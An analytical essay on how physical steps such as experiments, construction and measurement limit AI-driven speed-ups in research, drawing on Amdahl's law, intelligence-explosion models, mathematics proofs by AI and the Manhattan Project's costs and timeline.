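# Limits of digital labour where construction and physical experiments are required

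## Digital labour and the physical steps it waits for

Digital labour is work that a person or an AI can do entirely through a computer and a network connection, such as reading papers, writing software, designing a part, analysing data or placing an order. A physical step is a part of a project that requires moving, building, processing or measuring matter. Most large projects include both. A drug company can design a molecule on a computer, but it then has to make the molecule, test it in animals and later in people, and wait for the results.

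AI now supplies digital labour quickly and in very large amounts. The claim at issue is that when reasoning becomes cheap and fast, the steps it cannot perform become bottlenecks, meaning the steps or inputs that set a project's pace when the others are plentiful. The claim concerns only speed, so a project may become cheaper or end in a better product and still take about as long as before. The claim also leaves open how many physical steps a project really needs, and most of the disagreement is about that number.

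### Four physical limits

Physical steps hold a project back in four ways, which a bakery can illustrate. The first is latency, the time one step takes from start to finish, however many copies of it run at once. Bread dough needs a few hours to rise, whether there is one bowl or a hundred. The second is throughput, the number of experiments or products that people can complete in a given time. An oven that holds twelve loaves needs ten batches to fill an order for 120, and a second oven doubles throughput. The third is information that nobody has measured yet. Nobody knows exactly how flour from a new mill will bake until someone bakes with it. The fourth is construction, since a baker without an oven must first get one built, however good the recipes are.

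Research runs into the same limits on a larger scale. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) gives the example of a crop meant to resist drought, which breeders can judge properly only after one or more growing seasons in varied climates. Particle physics depends on machines like the Large Hadron Collider, which take years to build and which many teams then compete to use. Existing data does not remove the need for new measurements. Hospital records show what occurred together under past conditions, but without further assumptions, nobody can reliably infer from them what a new treatment would cause.

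Latency matters most when steps have to follow one another. Serial depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence because each needs the result of the last. A project that needs N experiments, has equipment that completes R of them a week, and has a serial depth of d rounds lasting L weeks each takes at least the larger of N ÷ R and d × L weeks. With 600 experiments, ten a week, and four rounds of three weeks, the equipment needs 60 weeks and the rounds take 12, so equipment is the bottleneck. Five times as much equipment lowers the minimum to 12 weeks. Adding more after that doesn't lower it further unless the rounds also become shorter or fewer.

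Much of the waiting in research comes from law, permission and custom rather than physical processes. In *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025) report that ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, and that peer review took 17 weeks in one study, although reviewers spend only about six hours on each review. Institutions could eliminate many of these delays by changing their rules, but a rule change cannot shorten the time a tumour takes to grow.

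Physical and administrative delays often occur in the same project. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biomedical researcher Blekhman argues for a strong limit and lists both mouse colonies that take many months to breed and grants that take 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Blekhman also describes Capable, a San Francisco startup that announced a laboratory able to go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. The company reached that speed partly by building its own animal facility and keeping veterinarians on standby, and partly by getting its protocols approved in advance, which removed an administrative delay.

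### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law is the rule that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. It comes from computer design. Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, was arguing against the hope that many processors working side by side would make computers enormously faster. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were housekeeping, which seemed to have to run in sequence. A special-purpose design might halve that share but would hardly cut it to a third, so the housekeeping alone would cap the gain at five to seven times. Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The usual formula is:

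speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of the original time that the improved part takes, and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

A 100-day project might consist of 30 days of reasoning and 70 days of experiments. Making the reasoning ten times faster would cut the project to 73 days, a speed-up of 1.37. Making it infinitely fast would save only three more days, because the experiments would still take 70. The speed-up would then be 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43.

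The possible speed-up depends on p, the share of a project's time that AI might shorten, and estimates of p differ widely. Blekhman assumes that reviewing literature and forming hypotheses take 5% of a research project, so speeding up those tasks could make the project at most about 1.05 times faster. Hebenstreit and colleagues asked eight senior biomedical researchers about projects they had led, and the answers put 73% of the time in cognitive tasks, which would allow a speed-up of 3.7 times. Part of the gap arises because Hebenstreit and colleagues count data analysis, ethics approval and publication as cognitive tasks, so their estimate of p includes months spent waiting for an editor.

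A robot can speed up pipetting but not cell division. Hebenstreit and colleagues therefore divide research time into a part that technology can compress and a part that it cannot. In their example, a 36-month project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, of which three months are biological processes that cannot be sped up. Making the cognitive work alone 100 times faster shortens the project to 12.2 months. Making the compressible laboratory work 25 times faster as well shortens it to 3.6 months, and the fixed biological processes then take up 83% of the project, up from 8%. The 25-fold figure is a scenario for future systems, and seven of the eight researchers thought it too high for carrying out experiments.

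### What the law leaves out

The formula treats the split between the two parts as fixed. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) lists this among the assumptions that no longer fit modern computers, and it fits research badly too, because better reasoning can reduce the number of experiments a project needs. To allow for that, divide the physical share by k, the factor by which the experiments shrink:

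speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ k + p ÷ s)

In the 100-day project, suppose reasoning becomes infinitely fast and also chooses experiments well enough that only a third as many are needed. The 70 days of experiments fall to about 23, and the speed-up is about 4.3 instead of 1.43. With reasoning at its original speed, the same cut in experiments would shorten the project to 53 days, a speed-up of 1.9. In this project, cutting the experiments to a third therefore saves more time than making reasoning infinitely fast.

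Cutting experiments saves time only if they would have run one after another or queued for the same equipment. If a laboratory runs all of them side by side in a single 70-day batch, dropping two thirds of them saves money but no time. To finish sooner in that case, the laboratory has to reduce the number of rounds or the length of each.

Some evidence on the size of k comes from automated laboratories, in which software chooses experiments and robots carry them out in a loop. *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gathered 63 benchmarks from 42 studies. It divided the number of experiments a reference method needed to reach a given result by the number the algorithm needed. The reported ratios ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. In the 100-day project with instant reasoning, a k of 6 gives a speed-up of 8.6.

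That figure probably overstates the algorithms' advantage, since the usual reference method was picking experiments at random, which most chemists don't do. In a simple simulated task with one temperature to set, human experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten. That factor of 1.3 gives a speed-up of only 1.9. The algorithm did better in a harder contest with ten variables and 50 expert chemists. The chemists led over the first five experiments, but the algorithm had passed them by the fifteenth, and within 50 it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did. All these programs search among settings that people have already chosen, so the results are little evidence of what an AI could do by devising a different and more informative experiment. Whether better reasoning can replace experiments on a large scale is a separate question.

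Amdahl's law also concerns a project of fixed size. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), which applies the law to AI agents, contrasts it with Gustafson's law, under which people can use extra capacity to take on more problems in the same time. A field with abundant AI reasoning might run a hundred projects at once instead of ten. Each would take as long as before, but the field would learn more per year if it had enough laboratories.

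### Amodei's five limits

Dario Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of 2024, approaches the question as an economist might. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, and the essay imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and has every tool of a person working remotely. An air force needs both planes and pilots, Amodei observes, and hiring more pilots does little once the planes run out. The thing to ask is how much more intelligence adds when other inputs are scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He names five things that limit those returns:

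- The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals run at a fixed speed, and many experiments have to follow one another because each builds on the last.
- The need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by speeding up the construction of a bigger accelerator.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so even a very powerful AI could predict only slightly further ahead than today's computers.
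- Constraints from humans. Clinical trials have legal requirements, people are slow to change their habits, and governments are hard to move. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, which both work technically.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimetre before they become unreliable.

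Amodei's list partly overlaps with the four physical limits. The speed of the outside world is latency multiplied by serial depth, and the need for data covers both missing measurements and unbuilt equipment. Intrinsic complexity falls outside the four, because better measurements of a chaotic system improve predictions very little. The list omits throughput as a separate limit, because Amodei expects that laboratories could run a great many experiments in parallel. He regards the latency of each experiment and the number of successive rounds as unavoidable. He therefore predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years but is very sceptical of 100 years in one.

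Amodei also expects intelligence to be heavily constrained in the short run but to find ways around more and more of the constraints in the long run, except for physical laws. An AI that has to wait for animal experiments today might develop a way to learn the same thing from cells in a dish, or help design a better system of clinical trials. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), a reply from an economics blog, puts more weight on human imperfections and on present legal and institutional constraints, and so predicts slower progress. That dispute is mostly about permission and custom, so faster laboratory work would not settle it.

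### The scarcity inversion

In *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (October 2026), Nathan DeBardeleben of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, starts from the similar premise that AI does nearly every scientific task on a computer better, faster and more cheaply than people. Parts of this premise are already visible. By mid-August 2026, according to figures DeBardeleben cites, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of AI agents for every human workday.

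DeBardeleben calls the result the scarcity inversion. Hypotheses, software and analysis become abundant, and four other things become scarce. The first is selection, which means deciding which questions and proposals deserve further attention. The second is physical access, which limits what anyone can test because accelerators have finite beam time and telescopes have limited schedules. The third is validation, which means establishing which claims the evidence supports, and how confidently. The fourth is institutional choice, which means deciding whether those claims justify acting or accepting a risk, and who answers for the decision.

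DeBardeleben imagines a search for a material that survives an extreme environment. AI agents propose ten thousand compositions, and simulation reduces these to forty. The programme picks six to synthesise, but only two fit the schedule of the available instrument. The constraint in this example is throughput, whereas Amodei worries about latency and assumes that work can run in parallel. Money can often relieve a shortage of throughput. Tomašev and colleagues, who also expect cheap hypotheses to accumulate faster than laboratories can test them, say the cost of physical testing will probably stay inelastic "in the absence of major investments".

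DeBardeleben objects to the scheme on the grounds that selection and validation consist largely of reasoning, so capable agents should reduce the work they require too. The reply is that some tasks need things from outside the computer. A model can't use a measurement that nobody has made, and only an institution can give a decision its authority and public standing.

The reply holds for physical access but is weaker for selection. If agents choose experiments better, a programme needs fewer of them, which is the factor k again. Some measurements are also unnecessary, since nobody has to drop each new stone to know that it will fall. DeBardeleben grants that a validated simulation can rule out many candidates before anyone tests them. But people need validation data from physical measurements to know where they can trust the simulation, so some measuring remains, and the argument alone does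 not establish how much. Institutions can delegate more of their authority or decide faster, so the wait for institutional authority belongs with the delays of law and custom.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, believes that the outside world limits the development of AI itself. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra, he named two findings that would count against this view: AI that transfers skills from games to open-ended tasks, and truly convincing simulations.

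Evidence from weapons, engines, medicines, materials and chips bears on three views about physical steps. The first is that these steps will keep progress close to its present pace. The second is that better reasoning and simulation will remove most of them. The third is that they do limit progress, but only until machines can do the physical work themselves. Mathematics serves as a comparison because ideas there can be proposed and checked entirely on a computer.

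## Mathematics and AI research: experiments that run on computers

Pure mathematics, which needs no physical steps beyond running a computer, sped up sharply in 2026 once reasoning became cheap. This is what one would expect if physical steps are what hold other fields back.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Much of the evidence involves Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the inputs at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Few people expected a proof so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that one might come with AI's help in 2050, according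 to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines long, and checking it took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules had compiled by 16:43 UTC on the day of release. Lean's own checker had gone through every module again by about 18:17, and at 19:05 a separately written checker accepted the whole proof after running for less than half an hour. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day. By then dozens of people had compiled the code, and two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement.

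A rival proof suggests how long the same job takes by hand. Hours after Alpöge's release, a Stanford mathematician announced a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier, and Williams reports that they were still working through it on 24 November.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems, about 9% of the roughly 4,000 it had given to an unreleased model. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

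The degree–diameter problem is a smaller example with a longer history. The aim is to find the largest possible network in which each point has at most a given number of links (the degree) and any point can be reached from any other within a given number of steps (the diameter). Anyone who finds a larger network can prove it by counting, and mathematicians keep a public table of the largest known networks for 126 combinations of degree and diameter. DeBardeleben counts 192 record replacements in 2026 up to 7 October, across 80 of the 126 entries.

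DeBardeleben warns that the table's history is incomplete and that the count does not establish that AI caused the increase. The increase coincided with the arrival of AI-assisted search, but a surge of interest among human searchers would look much the same in the table. The Riemann proof and the OpenAI manuscripts are stronger evidence of AI's effect on mathematics, because people know which system did the work.

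### What became scarce in mathematics

Once proofs became easy to produce, mathematicians lacked capacity for other work, which DeBardeleben lists as formalising (rewriting a problem and its proof in a language like Lean), independent review, correction, and absorbing results into the body of mathematics. When Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after OpenAI's release, 42% of the 372 problems came with a complete Lean proof. People had to check the others by reading them, and errors turned up. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported the first withdrawals within 24 hours, and another 14 proofs had needed repairs by 10 October. Leech and colleagues consider that normal for mathematics at the frontier.

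After a computer has checked a Lean proof, people still have to confirm that the formal statement it proves means what mathematicians meant by the original problem. Experts had already written and vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis as part of Lean's library, so it was quicker to settle than hundreds of obscure problems. Most open problems have had no such preparation, and as of 10 October nobody had confirmed that OpenAI's formal statements matched the originals.

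Understanding a result takes longer still. Alpöge tried to produce a version of his proof that people could read, but it ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). Mathematicians valued the problem partly because they expected any solution to require a new kind of mathematics. Williams writes that the proof is too long and rough for anyone to say yet whether it contains such mathematics.

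In *The Industrialization of Noise*, the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton (2026) treat this as a reason to doubt that the releases are progress at all. They repeat an argument they first made with Alan Perlis in 1979, that people come to believe a theorem only after a community has read, criticised, generalised and used it. That process depends on human attention, which is in fixed supply. They call OpenAI's release industrial pollution because large numbers of unread manuscripts make the valuable ones harder to find.

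Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is more hopeful. He knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's results, but he has no doubt that if mathematicians understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they could do new things with them, some of practical value. He wants human understanding to stay at the centre of mathematics, and says the alternative is to leave understanding and applying the results to AI as well.

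Human attention limits mathematics only as long as people insist on understanding the results themselves. Once Lean has checked a theorem, another AI can build on it whether or not anyone has read the proof. By contrast, delegating more work to AI can't supply a missing measurement of a material's properties. DeMillo and Lipton would probably answer that a theorem nobody understands is not yet knowledge, but that objection is about what mathematics is for, not how fast proofs can be produced.

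### Three feedback loops in AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments are digital. A researcher changes how a model learns, trains it and measures how well it performs. But the experiments run on physical chips, and a company has a limited number of them. This limits how many experiments researchers can run in a week (throughput), and each training run also takes time to finish (latency).

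AI can increasingly do AI research, so its progress may become self-reinforcing. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops through which AI could produce better AI. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and the tools around a model. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips and better ways of making them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and run more chip factories.

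| Loop | Main delay | Chance that the loop alone would make progress accelerate | Room for growth in effective computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model: about three months | About 50% | About a trillionfold |
| Chip technology | Fitting new technology into factories and making new chips: many months | About 65% | About a millionfold |
| Chip production | Building new factories: years | About 80% | About 100,000-fold on Earth |

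Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they do not account for regulation or conflict. "Effective computing" treats better software as equivalent to more chips, so halving the calculations a program needs counts as doubling the effective computing available to it.

Only the software loop avoids manufacturing, because a company can copy a better algorithm onto the chips it already owns. A better chip design doesn't improve AI until a factory has made the chips, and chip researchers have to test many of their ideas in the physical world. The production loop consists almost entirely of physical steps.

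Forethought thinks the slower loops are also the most likely to accelerate. Doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many new robots and factories they can build, if materials don't run short, whereas software improvements get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. So manufacturing would delay this kind of growth but not necessarily weaken it. For the next few years, though, the important question is how much progress can come from software alone.

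### The case for a software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothesised runaway increase in AI ability that comes from better software on a fixed stock of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the point where AI can do every task in AI research. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the chips that trained the model could then run a huge number of copies. Forethought expects these copies to do the work of millions of top researchers. However, the first such systems might need a lot of computing to match one human expert. The workforce would then start much smaller and grow as software improved.

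In a toy model of what could happen next, a fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If the second takes only 3 papers and the third 4.5, they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. If each doubling continued to take three quarters as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into eight months. In reality, physical limits would slow progress before that.

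The outcome depends on a number that Forethought calls the returns to software research, written here as r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. For software to double again, the total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), but twice as many AI researchers are now doing it. Therefore:

length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2

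Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more if r is below 1. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. With r at 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress could therefore be fast for a while even with r below 1, since all five doublings together give about a 30-fold improvement in under a year.

Forethought estimates r from past progress, mostly using work by the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Epoch's central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic problem. Those figures cover efficiency but not new abilities, so Forethought raises its own estimate to between 1 and 4. It then lowers the estimate to between 0.5 and 2 because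 the chips in its scenario are fixed. That range includes 1, so the data don't show whether progress would accelerate.

It is also hard to measure how close AI research is to the starting condition for the runaway Forethought describes, which is that AI can do all of the research tasks. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday measures how much AI works, but as DeBardeleben points out, more activity doesn't necessarily mean more scientific progress. The figure also doesn't show which tasks still need people.

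### Whether scarce computing stops it

Forethought lowered its estimate of r because the stock of chips was growing during the years when researchers were improving software. The extra chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in the historical estimates may have come from the chips. If so, millions of AI researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips would spend much of their time waiting to run experiments.

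Economists would describe this as a disagreement about the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between research labour and computing is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps the speed of progress, however many AI researchers there are. If it is above 1, more or better thinking can keep making up for the missing experiments.

Forethought gives several reasons to expect that thinking could make up for much of a shortage of computing power. More efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. Researchers can also extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the important results are in. They could also focus on work that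 needs little computing power, such as improving a model's instructions or the tools it uses.

How many more experiments better software allows depends on how large a useful experiment has to be. Suppose that better software cuts the computation needed to train any given model to a tenth. Researchers who can learn what they need from the same models as before can now run ten times as many experiments, but those who have to test each idea on the largest model their chips can train can run no more than before, because the largest model has grown as well. The GPT-4 result suggests that small experiments can be enough, but it covered only certain properties, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one.

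Forethought also concedes that its workarounds would take effort and slow things down. Past researchers may have found easy improvements each time more chips became available, which would not happen with a fixed stock. Forethought regards the question as open.

Better-chosen experiments would help too, through the same factor k that shortens a laboratory project. If AI researchers needed half as many runs to learn the same thing, they could learn twice as much from a fixed stock of chips.

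Evidence from inside companies is hard to interpret. OpenAI has reported a record number of experiments per active experimenter, but its computing capacity was also growing, which DeBardeleben notes may explain part of the increase. A clean test would require a company to automate its research without adding chips.

Training time is a separate limit. If each generation of AI takes three months to train, only four generations fit into a year, however good the researchers are. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If software becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make its training runs three times shorter and use the remaining factor of ten to train a larger model. A two-month run would then take about 20 days, and later gains could shorten it further. Some improvements, such as short additional training for a particular skill, don't require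 a long run. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it, but acknowledges that progress might depend on runs that can't be shortened.

### Bounded parallelisation

Trammell (2026), an economist at Epoch AI, finds it implausible that research could speed up without limit as researchers multiply, which the usual growth models allow. These models include diminishing returns, but in them enough researchers can still make technology advance at any speed. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, he points out that two teams that discover the same algorithm contribute no more than one team would, whereas a second identical factory doubles output. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

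Trammell gives the example of a robot factory where engineers are trying to make robots faster or more cheaply. Productivity won't double within ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers join the team. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many ideas at once, which could raise the limit on how fast productivity can grow, but someone has to build the simulator first.

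Trammell calls tools that divide and coordinate research "parallelisation technology". In his model, the research effort that counts is the total supply of research inputs or the amount that existing tools can divide and coordinate, whichever is smaller. If a company can run a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, a second million adds nothing. Software that organises AI agents into teams is an early example of a tool that raises this limit.

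AI research isn't perfectly parallel, partly because training runs have serial depth, meaning that some calculations have to wait for earlier ones. Extra chips therefore allow more runs at the same time but don't shorten each run. Shortening runs takes a technical advance, such as faster chips, which would make software progress depend on manufacturing again. Better algorithms might also shorten them, as Forethought hopes.

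A company also cannot avoid successive rounds of experiments by trying every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. Storing them all with present technology would require a structure so large that light could not cross it in the age of the universe.

The other obstacle is coordination. A million AI researchers need to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and spread out across the promising directions. Copies of one model tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. In other ways copies are easier to coordinate than people, because they can start with the same knowledge and share code and records without years of training. Trammell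 expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can work together, after which raising the limit will again require research.

Mathematics fits this picture fairly well. OpenAI's 4,000 problems were easy to divide, because a proof in number theory doesn't have to wait for one in geometry. A single problem is a harder case. OpenAI used as many as 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, but that number doesn't show how much the last thousand agents added. Improving one AI model is more like solving Navier–Stokes than solving the 4,000 separate problems, because the improvements have to work together.

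What happens after automation depends on how fast the limit rises, and Trammell describes three possible outcomes:

- Parallelisation technology improves at least as fast as research inputs grow. The limit never binds, and the usual prediction of an explosion stands.
- It improves more slowly than research inputs grow but faster than technology as a whole. An explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
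- It improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

This adds a condition to Forethought's test. If software has improved more slowly than the research effort behind it, both Forethought's model and Trammell's predict no explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If software has improved faster, Forethought's model predicts an explosion, but in Trammell's the outcome also depends on how quickly the limit rises, which has yet to be measured. Forethought's growth curves can't be used to measure this because they leave out duplicated work. Past data may not be enough either, because Trammell thinks that research was usually short of researchers, not of ways to organise them.

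Despite this disagreement, Trammell still thinks automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion. He expects AI to speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of copies. Each copy may become a better judge of which experiments to run, and future AI teams could think in more varied ways than human teams.

Trammell also proposes an experiment in which larger and larger groups of AI agents work on the same well-defined problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. Every group would have the same amount of time, which would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find over time. Researchers would look for the group size at which additional agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. They would then spend more on coordination tools and measure how much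 that size changes. A large change for a modest investment would point towards the first outcome, and little change would point towards the third.

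## The atomic bomb and the move from tests to simulation

Mathematicians can develop and check a proof entirely on a computer, but the physicists who saw in 1939 how an atomic bomb might work still needed materials that nobody had in usable amounts. Making those materials took most of the money and workers of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first bombs. Half a century later, the United States stopped nuclear test explosions and began to rely on simulation, but by then it had many measurements that the wartime physicists lacked.

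### From fission to the first test

In 1934 the physicist Enrico Fermi bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its atoms without realising it. The chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified the fragments in December 1938. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch then calculated that the split, which Frisch named fission, released an enormous amount of energy. Fission also released neutrons, which might split more atoms in a chain reaction.

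Physicists soon had questions that they could not answer by reasoning alone. Natural uranium is over 99% uranium-238 and only 0.7% uranium-235, a slightly lighter form. Fermi guessed that slow neutrons split uranium-238, but by March 1940 measurements had shown that they split uranium-235. A bomb would require a chain reaction with fast neutrons. Gosling (2010) explains in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history, that nobody could do the necessary experiments without samples enriched in uranium-235.

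Plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, offered a second route to a bomb. Most of the dates below come from Grant's (2021) Los Alamos timeline in *Atomic number 94*.

| Date | Event | Time since the discovery of fission |
|---|---|---|
| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission | – |
| February 1941 | Chemists in California confirm the discovery of plutonium | 2 years 2 months |
| August 1942 | Chemists isolate a visible speck of plutonium, about a millionth of a gram | 3 years 8 months |
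| December 1942 | Fermi's team achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction | 4 years |
| October 1943 | Construction of the first large plutonium reactor begins at Hanford, Washington | 4 years 10 months |
| September 1944 | The Hanford reactor starts up | 5 years 9 months |
| February 1945 | The first Hanford plutonium reaches Los Alamos, New Mexico, where scientists are designing the bombs | 6 years 2 months |
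| July 1945 | First test | 6 years 7 months |

### Where the money and workers went

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists each site's cost through the end of 1945, using figures from the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Wellerstein (2013) also gives the official history's split of these costs into plant and operations. "Plant" probably means construction and other one-off costs.

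| Site or activity | Cost, millions of dollars at the time | Share of total | Part of that cost spent on plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly enriching uranium) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford (making plutonium) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Raw materials | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos (designing the bombs) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Other research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
| Heavy-water plants and government overhead | 64 | 3% | 60% |
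| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

The workforce was even more lopsided. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) uses the project's personnel records, which show that employment peaked at 125,310 in mid-1944. Los Alamos and its related sites had at most a couple of thousand of these workers, or under 2%. Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, including those who left. Turnover among construction workers at Hanford averaged 20% a month.

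J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb". Germany had scientists whose understanding was not far behind, but Wellerstein points out that it never came close to an industrial programme. Britain made important early theoretical contributions but could not spare the resources for a full programme while fighting for survival.

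These shares measure cost and labour, not time. Los Alamos used 4% of the money, but its design work ran for more than two years alongside the construction, and a delay there could have held up the whole project.

The project spent some of its money on alternatives because nobody knew which methods would work. It built three kinds of uranium enrichment plant at once, as well as the plutonium reactors. It also built heavy-water plants in case graphite, which the Hanford reactors needed to slow neutrons, worked poorly. Theorists who knew in advance which methods would succeed could have saved a great deal of money. They would have saved less time because the project pursued the alternatives in parallel, although it could have used the spare money and workers to speed up the best plant.

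### The plutonium surprise

Los Alamos had two possible designs for a plutonium bomb and concentrated on the much simpler one. Glenn Seaborg, one of plutonium's discoverers, had warned that plutonium-239, the form the project wanted, could absorb another neutron and become plutonium-240 if it stayed in a reactor for long. Plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously far more often, which could make a bomb of the simpler design go off too early and fail.

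The danger was therefore known in theory, but somebody had to measure how serious it was. The first specks of plutonium could not show this, because they came from a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, and the contamination built up inside reactors. In the *Introduction* to their technical history of wartime Los Alamos, Hoddeson and Westfall (2010) describe three graduate students who drove to a log cabin in a canyon every day for eight months to look for spontaneous fission. On 5 April 1944, their professor, Emilio Segrè, received the first reactor-made sample, which came from a small experimental reactor at Oak Ridge and contained plutonium-240.

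On 17 July the project abandoned the simple design for a plutonium bomb. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the first Hanford reactor was almost complete by then, the second was half built, and work on the third had not started. Hanford's plutonium would be useless in the war unless Los Alamos could make the harder design work.

The planners of 1943 could have waited for the measurement before building Hanford, which would have delayed construction by at least six months. They could also have built at once and either relied on the simple design or worked hard on both. They built at once and came closest to relying on the simple design alone. The Department of Energy's *The Manhattan Project, An Interactive History* records that the official in charge gave the harder design low priority because the other seemed so simple and practical.

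With hindsight, it would have been worth working on both designs in case the simple one failed. That would have required more effort from a laboratory that took 4% of the budget, to protect the investment in a site that took 21%. But skilled people were scarce, and in 1943 nobody knew how likely the simple design was to fail.

### What better theorists could have shortened

The largest delay that better thinking might have prevented came before the bomb project began. Four years passed between Fermi's experiment and the recognition of fission, even though some scientists had noticed that his products resembled lighter elements. A better theorist might have seen what that meant and asked for the decisive chemical test. But that is a high standard, since in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr all doubted that anyone would soon get useful energy from the atom.

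More theorists and experimenters could also have prepared the harder plutonium design earlier. If Hanford's schedule had stayed the same, this would have saved at most about five months, because the first Hanford plutonium arrived in February 1945 and the test took place in July. It would have saved less if the first shipments were too small for a bomb.

Faster design work would have saved almost no time on the uranium bomb. According to Atomic Archive, Los Alamos froze the design in February 1945 and was confident enough to skip a test. The bomb was not used until August, because Oak Ridge was still producing the enriched uranium.

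More theorists could not have measured plutonium-240 before a sample existed. They could have helped engineers design better reactors and enrichment plants, but workers still had to build and run them until enough material had accumulated. Money and priority did speed up those steps. The project went from plans on paper to its peak workforce in 22 months, in an economy that was already rapidly expanding war production.

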